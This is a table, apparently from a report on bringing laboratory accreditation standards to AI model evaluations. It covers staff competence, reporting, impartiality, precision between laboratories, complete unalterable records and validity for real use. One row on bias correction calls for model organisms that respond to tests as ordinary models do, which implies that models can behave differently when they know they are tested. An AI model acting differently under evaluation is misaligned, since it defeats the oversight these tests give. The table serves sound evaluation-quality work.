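| Staff competence | Now | Tests on transcripts with known answers |
| Facilities and faulty work | Now | Checks for outside connections, monitoring, a rule for stopping, prompt notification |
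| Reporting | Now | A stated measurand, exact settings, uncertainty and what the result leaves out |
| Precision within one laboratory | Now for downloaded models | Repeats, rescoring and human checks of the judge |
| Impartiality: dependence on access | With better access | Someone other than the developer decides who may test |
| Publication of every result | With better access | A contract signed before the test |
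| Control of hosted models | With better access | A fixed version, kept available for repeats |
| Complete records | With better access | Visible reasoning, and files that the developer can't alter |
| Precision between laboratories | After further research | A collaborative study with at least eight laboratories |
| Correction for bias | After further research | Model organisms that respond to tests as ordinary models do |
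| Validity for real use | After further research, with better access | Audited samples of what deployed models actually did |
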